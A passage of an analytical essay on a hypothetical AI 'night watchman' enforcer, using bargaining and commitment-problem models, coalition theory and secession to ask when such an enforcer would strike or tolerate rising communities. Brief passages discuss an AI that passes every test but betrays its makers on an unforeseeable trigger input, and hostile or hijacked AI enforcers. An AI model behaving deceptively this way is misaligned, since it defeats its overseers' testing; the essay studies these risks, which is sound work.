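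Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments fight when a deal would leave both better off. If a war ends with one country holding a province, both could have agreed to that beforehand and avoided the losses of fighting. The lack of a world government to stop them does not explain why they reject such a deal. Fearon found two convincing reasons. Governments may misjudge each other, because each knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does and gains by exaggerating them. They may also understand each other perfectly but be unable to trust each other to keep the deal.

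He compares the second situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace, but who would each happily shoot the other in the back. With an effective sheriff in town, they could agree to leave each other alone. In a patchwork, the enforcer is the sheriff, so two communities can make a deal and expect the enforcer to punish whichever breaks it. But nobody above the enforcer can guarantee a deal between it and a community that is catching up.

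### A prize divided twice

In a simple model, the enforcer and one community have to divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. The prize might be tax revenue or control of a disputed region. If they fight, the winner takes everything that remains, so a war this year settles both prizes and a war next year settles only the second. The enforcer would win with probability q₁ this year and q₂ next year, and q₂ is lower because the community is growing. War costs the enforcer c in either year. Next year the community will make an offer that the enforcer must accept or go to war.

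It is easiest to start with next year. A war would then be worth q₂ − c to the enforcer, so the community offers exactly that much and the enforcer accepts. This year, the most the community can give up is the whole prize. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + q₂ − c to the enforcer, and attacking now is worth 2q₁ − c. The enforcer attacks if

q₁ − q₂ > 1 − q₁.

If q₁ is 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.05, so the enforcer attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall below 0.90. It tolerates a fall to 0.92 but attacks if it expects a fall to 0.50, which would raise the community's chance of winning from 5 to 50 percent. In general, the enforcer attacks if it expects the community's chance of winning to more than double.

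Even in the second case, a deal could leave both sides better off than war. Suppose that war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Attacking now is worth 1.8 to the enforcer and, on average, nothing to the community. If the community gave up all of this year's prize and 0.85 of next year's, the enforcer would have 1.85 and the community 0.15. But next year the community will need to offer only 0.4 to avoid a war. Both sides know this today, so the enforcer has no reason to believe a promise of 0.85.

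As Fearon puts it, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept. The enforcer in this example fears that peace, not an attack by the community next year. Fearon thinks the same fear partly explains why German leaders risked a general war in 1914, when Russia's military power was growing. A stronger Russia might never have attacked, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and the German and Austrian governments thought that pressure might break up Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but everyone would have known that nobody could enforce the promise.

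### How much depends on the assumptions

The enforcer's losses from war drop out of the condition because they reduce what it gets by the same amount whether it fights now or waits. If it waits, the community subtracts them from its offer. If the enforcer made next year's offer instead, it could keep what both sides save by not fighting. With the figures above, it would then tolerate a fall to 0.70.

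A longer future makes the enforcer more willing to attack. With ten yearly prizes instead of two, and the same drop in strength after the first year, one whole prize from the community makes up for a much smaller share of what the enforcer will lose. The enforcer would attack if it expected its chance of winning to fall below about 0.94, so even the fall to 0.92 would lead to war. An AI that expects to keep the peace for centuries might react to changes that an elected government would ignore.

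Lasting damage, by contrast, discourages attack. In Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), war permanently destroys a fraction d of whatever the two sides are dividing, and the declining side makes the offers. If that side cares enough about the future, it attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d). That threshold is about 11 percentage points if war destroys 10 percent of the prize, but only about 2 points if war destroys 2 percent. An enforcer that could disable an opponent's weapons cleanly, as Neyman hopes, would therefore have less reason to tolerate a rising community than one that had to flatten its cities.

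Powell shows that the same mechanism explains several kinds of war. Fighting follows when power shifts in a single period by more than the two sides would together lose by fighting. One such shift happens when a side gives up the chance to strike first. Suppose the enforcer would win 95 percent of the time if it attacked and 70 percent of the time if the community attacked first. The gap of 0.25 is larger than the two sides' combined losses from war, 0.2, so no division of a single prize would leave both willing to wait. Spreading the enforcer's computers over many sites would narrow the gap. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own, since even in July 1914 leaders did not reason that one side was bound to attack regardless of any agreement. He thinks such advantages more often make other disputes harder to settle.

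A slow rise may be harder for the enforcer to handle than a fast one. If it applied the two-year test afresh at each step, it would let the community's chance of winning rise from 5 to 10 percent, then to 20, 40 and 80, without ever choosing to fight. An enforcer that looked further ahead would add up the steps and fight at the beginning, when the community had done very little to deserve it.

The community can avoid this by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that a rising state may benefit from doing so, and that European powers that won territory sometimes let their rivals take compensating gains. In a patchwork, a community about to reach 50 percent could hand over enough chips to stay at 10 percent. It would be worse off than if it had risen unopposed, but much better off than in a war it had a 5 percent chance of winning. A cap on capability can therefore protect the community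 that accepts it as well as its neighbours.

### An enforcer that wants no share

A night watchman has no interest in tax revenue or territory. This removes the motive for war in the example, since a community that grew rich and drove harder bargains would take nothing the watchman cares about. Unfortunately, it also means the community can't buy the watchman off, even with the whole of this year's prize. The watchman cares whether the community will later be free to attack its neighbours, and the community can offer only another promise not to attack them.

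Suppose disarming the community now would kill 1,000 people. If the enforcer waits until the community is too strong to stop, there is a 1% chance that the community will start a war that kills a million. Waiting therefore has an expected death toll of 10,000, so an enforcer that only minimised expected deaths would attack, even though the community would almost certainly have stayed peaceful. A rule against striking first would protect harmless communities, but also the few that were planning a war. The choice is much easier early on, when the enforcer may only have to cut the power to an unfinished training run.

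Powell describes another reason for war, which applies even if nobody is rising. A government that wants only to keep things as they are must pay for its defences every year, and it may decide that one war to remove the threat would cost less. Guarding against a hostile community for centuries could be very expensive. But an enforcer would still have to watch all the other communities, so destroying one would probably save it little.

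### Arming in secret

So far the community has grown stronger without deciding to. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a government's decision to invest in its military. They show that this changes the result, and that peace prevails if the rival can see the decision perfectly. The larger the expected shift, the more certain the community can be that arming would bring a war. It would not begin a project that would raise its chance of winning from 5 to 50 percent, because it would know that the enforcer would attack before the project was finished. It might still go ahead with a smaller project that raised its chance to 8 percent.

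The danger of war comes from arming that the enforcer may fail to detect. A community might hope to finish building its arsenal before the enforcer notices. Knowing this, the enforcer may attack a community that it only suspects of arming.

An example with invented numbers shows how much inspection matters. Suppose one community in five is secretly arming, an attack always succeeds, and being overtaken would be ten times as bad for the enforcer as a preventive war. The enforcer should then attack any community it thinks is more than 10 percent likely to be arming. If inspectors catch nine out of ten arming communities, a community that passes inspection has only a 2.4 percent chance of arming, and the enforcer leaves it alone. If they catch only half, that chance rises to 11 percent, so the enforcer would attack every community that passed, and eight out of nine of those communities would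 be innocent.

Military superiority makes mistaken attacks more likely. If a new weapon halved what the enforcer would lose by attacking, a suspicion of only 5 percent would be enough to justify an attack. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, a far weaker country, believing it was hiding chemical and biological weapons, but found no stockpiles. An unbeatable enforcer with poor inspectors could make the same mistake repeatedly, so honest communities have a strong interest in showing inspectors everything they need to see.

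Debs and Monteiro's result is less reassuring when a community gains strength by accident. A country has to decide to build a missile, but a community that buys chips for medical research could also use them to design weapons. One of its researchers might also find a training method that doubles what the chips can do. The threat of war cannot deter an unplanned discovery, but it could deter the community from using the discovery if the enforcer could check whether it had.

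### Promises that an AI could keep

Inspection does not solve the commitment problem, because it shows what a community is doing now, not what it will do when it is stronger. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) suggests that AI could help with this too. Groups with very different values could agree on a compromise, jointly design AI systems whose goal is to uphold it, and give those systems the military power to enforce it. The paper presents this as speculation, but it cites Fearon and says that the ability to build AI with arbitrary goals "could provide a solution to commitment problems".

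Human promises are hard to check. A president may be lying, may change her mind or may lose the next election. An AI system's goals could last much longer. Its makers could store many identical copies and use digital error correction, which repairs damaged data, to keep the copies from changing. They could also test the system in thousands of simulated crises and try to read its intentions from its internal workings. If its goals seemed to drift after years of work, they could start an untouched copy and ask it for a ruling.

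Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest system might behave well in every test and betray its makers only when it met an input they could not produce in advance, such as the factors of an enormous number. Reading its internal workings might expose the plan, but nobody knows how readable advanced systems will be. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eventually build highly transparent systems if it devoted great resources to doing so. They do not claim that this would be possible as soon as such AI exists, and Neyman's plan might need it within a year or two.

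In a patchwork, inspectable AI could make the enforcer's promises much more believable. If members can verify that it will never tax them or choose their religion, they have less reason to arm against it. But the two-year example depends on the community's promise. To make that promise credible, the community would have to give its military AI a goal that its leaders could not later change, such as refusing to fight for more than 0.15 of next year's prize. The enforcer would also have to be sure that the community had no other army, because the promise would be of little use if the community could secretly build a second military AI.

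Finnveden and colleagues' strongest claims about stability concern an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. Such an institution could hold everyone else to their agreements, but it would itself be the supreme enforcer. The technology could help create an enforcer that members trust, but that would not mean the enforcer could safely let one of them catch up.

### Is commitment what is missing?

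One reader who replied to *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* doubted that AI would add much, arguing that countries can already make very strong commitments. They could agree, for instance, to launch a nuclear attack on any of them that breaks a certain rule. The reader argued that they don't do this because they "don't know what they want to commit to". The reader also noted that powerful countries rarely submit to impartial judges, although suitable people exist, and thought an AI enforcer's main value might be that it would not exploit its powers for other ends.

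Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* takes the opposite view. It cites standard theories of international relations, according to which conflict is hard to avoid indefinitely mainly because countries cannot reliably commit to peace. This inability also costs them money in peacetime, through arms races and lost trade.

The reader's nuclear example is weak. If a country broke the rule, the others would have to start a nuclear war they would much rather avoid, so the offender might reasonably expect them to back down. That is itself a commitment problem, and an AI that would certainly carry out a milder punishment might solve it. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* gives this side some support. It finds that many agreements made now about how to share the wealth that advanced AI may bring would not be possible by default,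 and that some would have to rely on AI to arbitrate and enforce them.

The reader's point about what to put in an agreement is stronger, because an AI can commit itself only to something its makers can specify. Another reader of Neyman's post asked what the watchman should do if the Chinese government sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. A treaty against invasion does not obviously cover this, and China and Taiwan would disagree about whether it did, even if the AI followed the text faithfully. A third reader expected any AI aligned well enough for the job to have many values besides peacekeeping, so the governments choosing it would not believe it was politically neutral.

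Better information about an opponent's aims can also make war more likely. In Powell's account of the 1930s, British leaders were at first unsure how much Hitler wanted. They became more willing to fight as they learned more, because they concluded they could not accept any terms that would satisfy him. If inspectors could read the goals of a community's military AI and found that it aimed to conquer its neighbours, the enforcer would know that no acceptable deal existed.

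A commitment device also has to exist before the dangerous shift in power begins. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's two explanations to the period before any state has ASI. It argues that both, but especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. During this period, the enforcer is the rising power and existing governments are the declining ones. Those governments may fear the peace the enforcer will impose, and they cannot use an enforcer that doesn't exist yet to guarantee a deal about whether to build it.

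### Bargaining when war is banned

If the founders get past that stage and the enforcer bans war, communities will still quarrel over land, water and money. The terms they reach will then depend on what replaces war when they can't agree.

Two communities share a valley worth 1. The stronger one holds 0.4 of it and would win a war for the whole valley with probability 0.8. If each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself, war is worth 0.7 to the stronger community and 0.1 to the weaker one. The weaker community would therefore rather hand over another 0.3 of the valley than fight. If the watchman bans war and present property rights apply whenever the two can't agree, the stronger community keeps its 0.4 and has to buy anything more.

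Most people would call that an improvement, but the stronger community loses at least 0.3. The ban is itself a sudden shift in bargaining power, so the stronger community has a motive to seize the valley before the watchman starts work. The founders could prevent this by granting the stronger community 0.7 in the treaty, which the watchman would then enforce. But like Neyman's power-weighted bargain, this would reward communities for arming during negotiations.

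Other fallbacks reward other kinds of strength. If each dispute goes to a court, communities will compete to influence the judges or the wording of the law. If nothing happens until both sides agree, the side that can wait longest has the advantage, and it may try to make waiting harder for the other by cutting off trade or chip supplies. One of Neyman's readers worried that the United States or China might order a superintelligence to disrupt the other's culture. The watchman could ban that too, but the line between propaganda and ordinary persuasion would be much harder to draw than a national border.

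A community that does badly under the chosen fallback cannot threaten war to get better terms. If it also lacks the votes to change the rules, it may decide its best remaining threat is to leave.

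## Coalitions and secession

The enforcer can usually ignore one weak community that threatens to leave, but the threat is serious if nine others might leave with it or fight beside it. So how the enforcer should treat a discontented community depends on what the communities could do together.

### A cap that tightens as communities multiply

Let the enforcer's capability be 1, and suppose each of n communities may have at most c. Together they have at most n × c, so the enforcer is stronger than all of them combined only if

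c < 1/n.

The cap must be below 10 percent with ten communities and below 0.1 percent with a thousand. If the enforcer is unwilling to fight anyone with half its strength, as in the breakout example, the caps must be below 5 percent and 0.05 percent respectively.

The number of communities can still grow under this rule if the enforcer grows quickly enough. If the number doubles from ten to twenty, an enforcer with 100 units has to reach 200 before every community can have the old allowance. Until then, newcomers' allowances come out of those of existing communities, which gives existing communities a reason to keep newcomers out. A community could also split in two on paper and claim two allowances. The enforcer could prevent this by dividing one total in proportion to population, but communities would then gain by adding people, and a community that could create digital citizens might add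 a million overnight.

The 1/n rule is stricter than necessary if some communities would never rebel. Suppose the enforcer has 100 units and seven out of ten communities rebel. If the other three stay neutral, the enforcer is safe with a cap just under 1/7, or about 14 percent. If those three fight on its side, the cap can be just under 25 percent, because at 25 units per community each side would have 175. With dependable allies, the enforcer could therefore allow every community two and a half times as much as the strict rule does. But if the allies changed sides, its 100 units would face 250.

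### Why the weak rarely unite against the strong

Balance-of-power theory predicts that countries will combine against any country that threatens to dominate them. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in *World Out of Balance* (2008) that this prediction fails once one country is far enough ahead, as they thought the United States was. Its rivals would need many partners, and each partner would prefer to leave the burden to the others. A country that armed heavily enough to challenge the United States would first frighten its own neighbours, who might ask the Americans for protection.

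The temptation to let others pay is called free riding, and Jonathan Bendor and Dilip Mookherjee analysed it in *Institutional Structure and the Logic of Ongoing Collective Action* (1987). In their model, each unit that a member contributes produces b units of benefit, shared equally among everyone. Members value next year's benefits at a fraction d of this year's. If anyone shirks, everybody stops contributing for good. When b × d is below 1, cooperation can last only in groups no larger than

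b(1 − d) / (1 − bd).

If b is 1.1 and d is 0.9, at most 11 members can cooperate. If members are slightly less patient, with d at 0.85, the limit falls to two. But if b rises to 1.2 while d stays at 0.9, b × d exceeds 1 and a group of any size can cooperate. So a larger coalition is harder to sustain only when its benefits are modest. The same arithmetic applies to members that pay for a shared enforcer, so free riding can weaken the enforcer as well as its opponents.

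Rebels also have to worry about moving first. Suppose a community would gain 1 from a successful revolt and lose 9 if the enforcer defeated and punished it. It should join only if it is at least 90 percent sure of success. If the revolt needs seven communities, and each of the other six is independently 95 percent likely to join, the chance that all six join is only 74 percent. To raise that chance to 90 percent, each would have to be more than 98 percent likely to join. An enforcer that promptly disarms the first rebel can therefore prevent a revolt that nearly everyone would have joined.

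History suggests that these obstacles matter. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little, Kaufman and colleagues, 2007) studied eight international systems spanning more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards a balance of power. In ancient China, for example, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one at a time between 230 and 221 BC. Qi, the last to fall, had stood aside while Qin conquered the others.

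The failure of communities to combine only partly benefits an enforcer. Qin began as one state among several, so the same failure could equally help a rising community conquer its neighbours. An enforcer that relies partly on its members' armies also cannot assume that those armies will turn up.

Nuno Monteiro, whose work with Alexandre Debs on secret arming appeared earlier, accepts that a dominant power may face no opposing coalition for a long time, but he denies that this brings peace. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), he argues that a weak country in conflict with the dominant power has no strong ally, so it has more reason to seek nuclear weapons. The dominant power may then go to war to stop it. In an earlier article, *Unrest Assured* (2011), he calculated that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended.

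Monteiro's argument still applies to a night watchman, although it would have fewer quarrels than the United States, which has commercial and political interests all over the world. A community that fears the enforcer and cannot find partners may conclude that its only protection is a secret AI project, which is what the enforcer must stop.

### Partners who may turn on one another

Members of a coalition also have to consider what will happen after they win. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2008) studied this in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. In their model, a group with more than half of the total strength can eliminate everyone else. Some of the winners may then eliminate the others in the same way, and nobody can make a binding promise not to. Each player wants first to survive, and then to hold the largest possible share of the final group's strength.

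If two players of unequal strength are left, the stronger eliminates the weaker. With three players of strengths 3, 4 and 5, any two could eliminate the third, but the weaker of the two refuses to join in because it would be eliminated next. All three survive because each needs the others as protection.

If a fourth player with strength 10 joins, the three weaker players eliminate it, because they have 12 between them and know they will be safe with one another afterwards. None of them would side with it instead. For example, the players with 5 and 10 could easily defeat the other two, but the player with 10 would then eliminate the player with 5. If the strongest player has 13 instead of 10, it outweighs the other three together and rules alone.

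The player with 10 could also save itself by becoming much weaker. If it cut its strength to 4.5, the players with 3 and 4 would rather partner with it than with the player with 5, because they would have a larger share of the resulting group. A community might similarly accept a low cap to make itself less frightening to its neighbours.

In the running example, suppose the communities have about 15 units each, with small differences between them, and the enforcer has 100. Under the model, seven communities would defeat the enforcer by about 105 to 100 and could trust one another afterwards. Any four that turned on the other three would later shrink to three themselves, so one of the four would refuse to take part. Larger factions would break up for the same reason.

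Eight communities together have 120 units, but under the model's rules they cannot overthrow the enforcer. After a victory, seven of them would eliminate the eighth, so the eighth will not join. The seven then face the enforcer and the excluded community, which together have 115. The extra community therefore makes the enforcer safer, although under the 1/n rule it should put the enforcer more at risk.

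Setting caps on this basis would be reckless, because the result depends on everybody foreseeing several rounds of betrayal. Real communities often stay loyal for reasons that the model omits, such as trade, religion or habit. The Allies did not fight one another as soon as they had beaten Germany in 1945, although their alliance broke down soon afterwards. A night watchman also differs from the model's players, because it does not seek to eliminate anybody who keeps the peace.

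### What AI advisers and binding agreements would change

If communities could use AI to make binding promises, they would overcome most of these obstacles. Eight communities could agree in advance that none of them would expel another. They could also sign a contract that takes effect only when enough of them have signed, so that none has to commit first. AI systems could check that each community had contributed its share, which would deal with free riding.

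The enforcer can use the same technology to divide the communities. In the example with strengths 3, 4, 5 and 10, the strongest player loses only because nobody can believe its promises. If it could credibly promise the weakest player safety, the two would have 13 units against 9. An enforcer whose aims every community can inspect is in a good position to make such a promise, because its founders designed it to protect peaceful members. Communities would have more trouble reassuring one another, since each would have to let its partners inspect its military AI. Binding agreements may therefore help an honest enforcer at least as much as they help rebels.

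AI advisers could help rebels coordinate even without binding agreements. If a human diplomat sounds out nine governments about a revolt, one of them will probably report it. An AI adviser might work out who would join without asking anybody. If many communities used copies of the same system, all the copies might recommend rebellion on the same day, leaving the enforcer no first mover to punish. The enforcer could prepare by running its own copy to see which conditions lead it to recommend rebellion.

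An enforcer might want to ban agreements directed against it. But communities have good reasons to cooperate on trade, policing and defence against a violent neighbour, and a defensive alliance looks much the same whether its members fear the neighbour or the enforcer. To find out which they fear, the enforcer might have to read private negotiations.

### A federation can fail in two ways

Members might have to combine to stop the enforcer if somebody captured it or it exceeded its remit, so coalitions are not always a danger to the order. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (2005), by Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast, starts from the problem that the centre of a federation needs enough authority to police the members but can take over their powers if it has too much. If the centre is too weak, the members stop contributing and the federation falls apart. The federation lasts only if the centre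 and the members all have their own reasons to keep the bargain.

The difficulty of leaving affects both problems. When leaving is hard, members are less likely to abandon the common defence, but the centre can demand more from them. In their model, constitutions also help members coordinate, as well as giving orders. With a clear written limit, every member knows which acts by the centre count as a breach, so they can all respond at once. For example, a patchwork's constitution might forbid the enforcer from ever removing a community's elected government. Members could act together on such a rule much more easily than on a general duty to be reasonable.

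One member can do little against a central enforcer unless other members agree that the enforcer has breached the constitution. In 1832 South Carolina declared that federal tariffs had no force within its borders. The other states did not agree that the tariffs breached the constitution, and none joined it. President Andrew Jackson threatened to use troops, and South Carolina backed down in 1833 after Congress agreed to lower the tariffs gradually. Jackson's victory depended partly on that concession, which an enforcer with a fixed code might be unable to make.

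De Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007), in *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia*, add that measures to solve one problem tend to worsen the other. They suggest in discussing Russia that a centre that is too strong can take so much that members no longer gain by taking part. An enforcer strong enough to defeat every secession could therefore still give its members more reasons to attempt one.

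### Whether to grant a right to secede

Yunker would give every member a permanent right to withdraw for any reason. Buchanan defends a narrower right in *Theories of Secession* (1997). He argues that a group may secede unilaterally only to remedy serious injustice, such as grave violations of its members' rights or the unjust seizure of its territory. Under this view, a state that treats everyone justly may refuse to let a group leave.

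He worries about what each rule would encourage governments to do. If any region with a majority for independence could leave, governments would have a reason not to create self-governing regions, since a region with its own parliament can organise a departure more easily. If only injustice gives a right to leave, a government that behaves well can grant more autonomy without risking a justified secession. The second rule suits a patchwork, where the enforcer is supposed to let communities run themselves.

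However, somebody has to decide whether an injustice has occurred. Buchanan wants international institutions to apply the rule to states, but a patchwork has no institution above the enforcer. If the enforcer judged complaints against itself, the right would be worth little. A court drawn from other communities would be fairer, though its members might have to rule for a weak neighbour against the enforcer that protects them all.

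Cass Sunstein opposed putting any right to secede in a constitution, though he accepted that a particular secession might be morally justified. He argued in 1991 that such a right would raise the stakes of everyday political decisions and create "dangers of blackmail, strategic behavior, and exploitation". A community that makes most of the patchwork's chips, for instance, could threaten to leave whenever it lost a vote on something unrelated. The others might build their own chip factories at great expense because they could no longer count on that community to stay.

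In *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession*, Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner (2025) answer Sunstein with a model of two states, one of which usually controls their joint government. In an invented example, each state produces 10 units a year alone, and together they produce 24. The larger state decides how to divide the 24 units in nine years out of ten. If the two cannot agree in a given year, each gets 7.

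Without a right to leave, the controlling community keeps 17 and offers the other only 7. The smaller community can expect an average of 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 17 = 8 a year. It would have 10 on its own, so it refuses to join, although the union could make both better off.

Now suppose either community may leave, at a one-off cost of 0.5 to each, and both value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. The larger community has to offer about 9.25 to stop the smaller one leaving. The smaller community then averages slightly more than 10 and joins, while the larger averages almost 14. The right to leave makes the union possible even though neither community ever uses it. However, this works only if the cost of leaving is low. If leaving cost each side 1 instead of 0.5, the smaller community's average would fall just below 10 and it would stay out.

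This reply to Sunstein is strong where one group would otherwise dominate the rest, and a permanently supreme enforcer resembles that case. It is weaker where power is more evenly spread, because a right to leave then does not change the bargain in the model. The model also assumes that a state that leaves goes back to producing its own 10 units and endangers nobody.

There is little experience to settle the argument. According to Leventoglu and colleagues, only the constitutions of Croatia, Ethiopia, Liechtenstein, and Saint Kitts and Nevis explicitly allow secession. *From Catalonia to California*, a study of constitutions from 1789 to 2015, reports that most countries that adopted such a right have broken up. The right might cause break-ups, or countries already at risk might be the ones that adopt it. For decades, the Soviet constitution gave republics a right to secede, but they managed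 to use it only when the central government was collapsing.

A supermajority requirement can make a right to secede less disruptive. In 1998 about 62 percent of voters on Nevis chose independence from Saint Kitts, but the constitution required two-thirds, so Nevis stayed and there was no war. Ethiopia's constitution also includes a right to secede, but it did not prevent the war that began in the Tigray region in 2020.

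The legal scholar Timothy Waters goes further than Buchanan and argues that, in Yugoslavia, "violent resistance to secession is the problem". *A More Orderly Disunion* (2020) objects that the slaveholding American states probably saw the Union's response in the same way. It adds that once the law recognises a right, more people become willing to use it. That seems likely, but more secessions would not necessarily mean more violence. If an enforcer would fight communities that secede despite a ban, a few orderly secessions might lead to fewer deaths than a single forbidden one.

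### Leaving with dangerous AI

Suppose a religious community leaves because it wants its own marriage laws and does not want to send its children to Scott Alexander's compulsory class. The children may be worse off, but people elsewhere are about as safe as before. But if the departing community owns an AI system that could design a deadly virus, everyone else has an interest in what happens to that system.

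Sunstein's worry about blackmail is also much more serious in this case. Suppose the departure would add a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a catastrophe that killed everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected eight million deaths a year, and the other communities would give up a great deal to avoid it. A general right to leave with such a system would therefore reward communities for building one, even if they never meant to leave.

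Buchanan's test does not separate these cases, because it depends on whether a community has suffered an injustice, not on what it could do after leaving. A badly treated community might have a strong moral claim to independence and also own the most dangerous AI in the world. If a ban on the most dangerous technologies still bound members after they left, as the Federal Union's would need to, that community could quit the enforcer's courts and taxes while inspectors continued to check its chips and training runs.

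Inspection has to continue after a community secedes, for as long as the community could build a dangerous AI. It could honestly show that it had no such system on the day it left and start building one the next morning. Without inspection, the enforcer might take years rather than months to detect this, and the earlier figures show how fast a longer detection time raises the lead that the enforcer needs.

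A community that leaves because the enforcer abused it will not want the same enforcer's inspectors. It might accept inspectors from neutral communities, using equipment that both sides had tested. These inspectors could report a breach but would have no power over the community's laws. The enforcer would still have to act on a reported breach, so the community would not be fully independent. A community that wants only its own laws might accept this limit. If it refuses every form of inspection, the others have good reason to ask what else it wants.

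### How one departure leads to another

One community's departure can lead others to leave, even if the first community is harmless. Suppose ten communities equally share the cost of an enforcer, which is 100 units a year. One would pay at most 11 for its protection, the next at most 12, and so on up to 20. Each pays 10, so all of them are content to stay.

If the community that values protection least now leaves, the other nine pay 11.1 each, and all of them stay. If the keenest community leaves instead, the result is very different:

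| Communities left | Share of the cost each must pay | Who leaves next |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11.1 | the one that would pay at most 11 |
| 8 | 12.5 | the one that would pay at most 12 |
| 7 | 14.3 | those that would pay at most 13 and 14 |
| 5 | 20 | all the rest |

The enforcer has lost all its funding, although nine of the ten communities were content at first. An enforcer that earns its own income, like Neyman's, avoids this kind of chain, and so does one with large reserves until they run out.

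An enforcer with its own income still has to consider what other communities learn when one leaves. Barbara Walter argued in *Reputation and Civil War* (2009) that governments with many potential separatists often fight the first one, even over land of little value, to discourage the others. An enforcer that reasoned this way would attack a harmless community because it feared a dangerous one later. It can avoid this by announcing in advance that it will let communities leave if they accept inspection and stop those that refuse, and by always following that rule. A dangerous community then learns nothing about its own chances from another's peaceful departure.

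Each departure may also make a hostile coalition easier to form. Communities outside the enforcer's jurisdiction can negotiate and train together without its knowledge, and they may shelter people or equipment from communities still inside. The enforcer should therefore apply the 1/n rule by counting every community that could join a war against it, including those that have left. If it counted only its remaining members, each departure would loosen the cap while also making the enforcer less sure of what its opponents owned.

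### Leaving for space

A community could also secede by going where the enforcer cannot easily follow. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* points out that authority once travelled only as fast as a messenger could walk, and asks what will hold civilisation together when even light is too slow. A radio message takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars and more than four years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun.

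At that distance, it becomes almost impossible to meet the condition from nuclear breakout that detection plus response must take less time than breakout. Even if someone at Proxima Centauri reported a breach immediately and the enforcer sent a force at 90 percent of the speed of light, the force would arrive nine years after the breach. At the growth rates used earlier for a cheating community, the enforcer would need to start about 250 million times stronger than the settlement. Growth might well slow long before then, but no plausible cap on it could make up for such a delay.

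Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, argued in *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018) that colonizing space would lead to constant danger of war. Settlements would develop different values, and perhaps different bodies and minds. They would be too far apart for a central government to police, and their latest information about each other would be years old, so none could be sure what another intended. Torres also doubted that deterrence would work among so many powers with such destructive weapons, and concluded that people should delay or avoid settling space.

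Deudney reaches a similar recommendation in *Dark Skies* (2020), but much of his argument concerns our own solar system, where messages take minutes or hours. He expects settlements there to seek independence and come into conflict with Earth. They would also control dangerous amounts of energy, since a settlement able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.

A group might also leave the planet to become strong enough to return. The forum post *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* warns that a defensive AI controlled by a government or a company might never settle space, because that would be outside its mandate. A hostile AI might then collect resources there unopposed. The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so solar panels around it that caught a millionth of its light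 would collect about 2,000 times the sunlight that falls on our planet. One reader of the post thought an AI on Earth would still have the advantage at first, because it could wreck a huge structure in space with a projectile, using fairly few resources.

The enforcer would probably have time to respond to a community seceding into space. A reader of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* doubted that anyone could secretly build self-copying factories and dominate the asteroid belt within a year, and compared today's efforts to a medieval blacksmith trying to match a modern battery factory. ASI might close that gap faster than the reader expected. But rockets and large structures in orbit are easy to see from Earth, so secession into the solar system would be harder to hide than a laboratory on the ground.

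In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series, the philosopher William MacAskill thinks it plausible that widespread settlement of other star systems could give defenders a permanent advantage. A defender could use the energy of a whole star, while an attacker would have only what it could send across light-years. If so, whoever first settled a star system could keep it indefinitely, and there might be peace without an enforcer. MacAskill is more concerned that the first division of the stars would then be very hard to change, whether they went to the first arrival or the highest bidder.

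On this view Torres is too pessimistic about conquest, although there is no evidence from actual star systems for either position. But an attacker may still be able to destroy a settlement it cannot conquer. A one-tonne object travelling at 90 percent of the speed of light carries the energy of about 28,000 megatons of TNT, more than 500 times the energy of the largest bomb ever tested. If it were launched from Proxima Centauri, light from the launch would reach us only about six months before the object did.

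Stone notes on LessWrong that most of the galaxy-wide dangers he lists spread by themselves or have unlimited range. One possibility is self-copying machines that consume everything they reach. Such dangers would remain even if every star system could defeat an invading fleet.

The people left behind also could not easily stop a powerful country from leaving. Stone doubts that a rival superpower could credibly threaten a suicidal nuclear war over being denied half the galaxy. An enforcer would need to secure any authority over distant settlements before the first ships leave, which is why Neyman's ban on early claims matters so much.

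### Enforcers sent with the settlers

Forethought's proposal to put a night watchman on every probe would remove the delay, because the enforcer would already be there. MacAskill describes how small spacecraft might carry an AI and tiny robots that build an industrial base on arrival. If the watchman controlled this base from the start, it would have its lead before anyone was there to challenge it. It could then watch each new factory as the settlers built it.

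The local watchman would still have to keep that lead. The 1/n rule would apply separately in every star system, so a watchman that let its settlers found more communities would have to tighten their caps or grow faster itself. It could expect no help from Earth if it fell behind. Its lead would have to be large enough to last through every bad year, and a watchman built for one probe might need to design its own successors with nobody outside to check them.

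If every settlement had an identical copy of one watchman, its behaviour would be predictable, but any mistake in its instructions would affect them all. A correction sent by radio would take tens of thousands of years to cross the Milky Way. The founders could repair a mistake only if local watchmen accepted such corrections, but then somebody who captured the transmitter, or could imitate it, might turn all the watchmen against their settlers.

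Some watchmen would probably fail even if their design was sound. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If settlers reached all of them and one watchman in a million broke down or was hijacked, 100,000 star systems would have no reliable enforcer. Strong defences might protect their neighbours from invasion, but not from a danger that spreads by itself. To guard against that, the remaining watchmen would have to keep enough force ready to act against another star system. The settlers there couldn't know whether the force was coming to protect them or conquer them until it arrived.

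## What limits on members' power do to their autonomy

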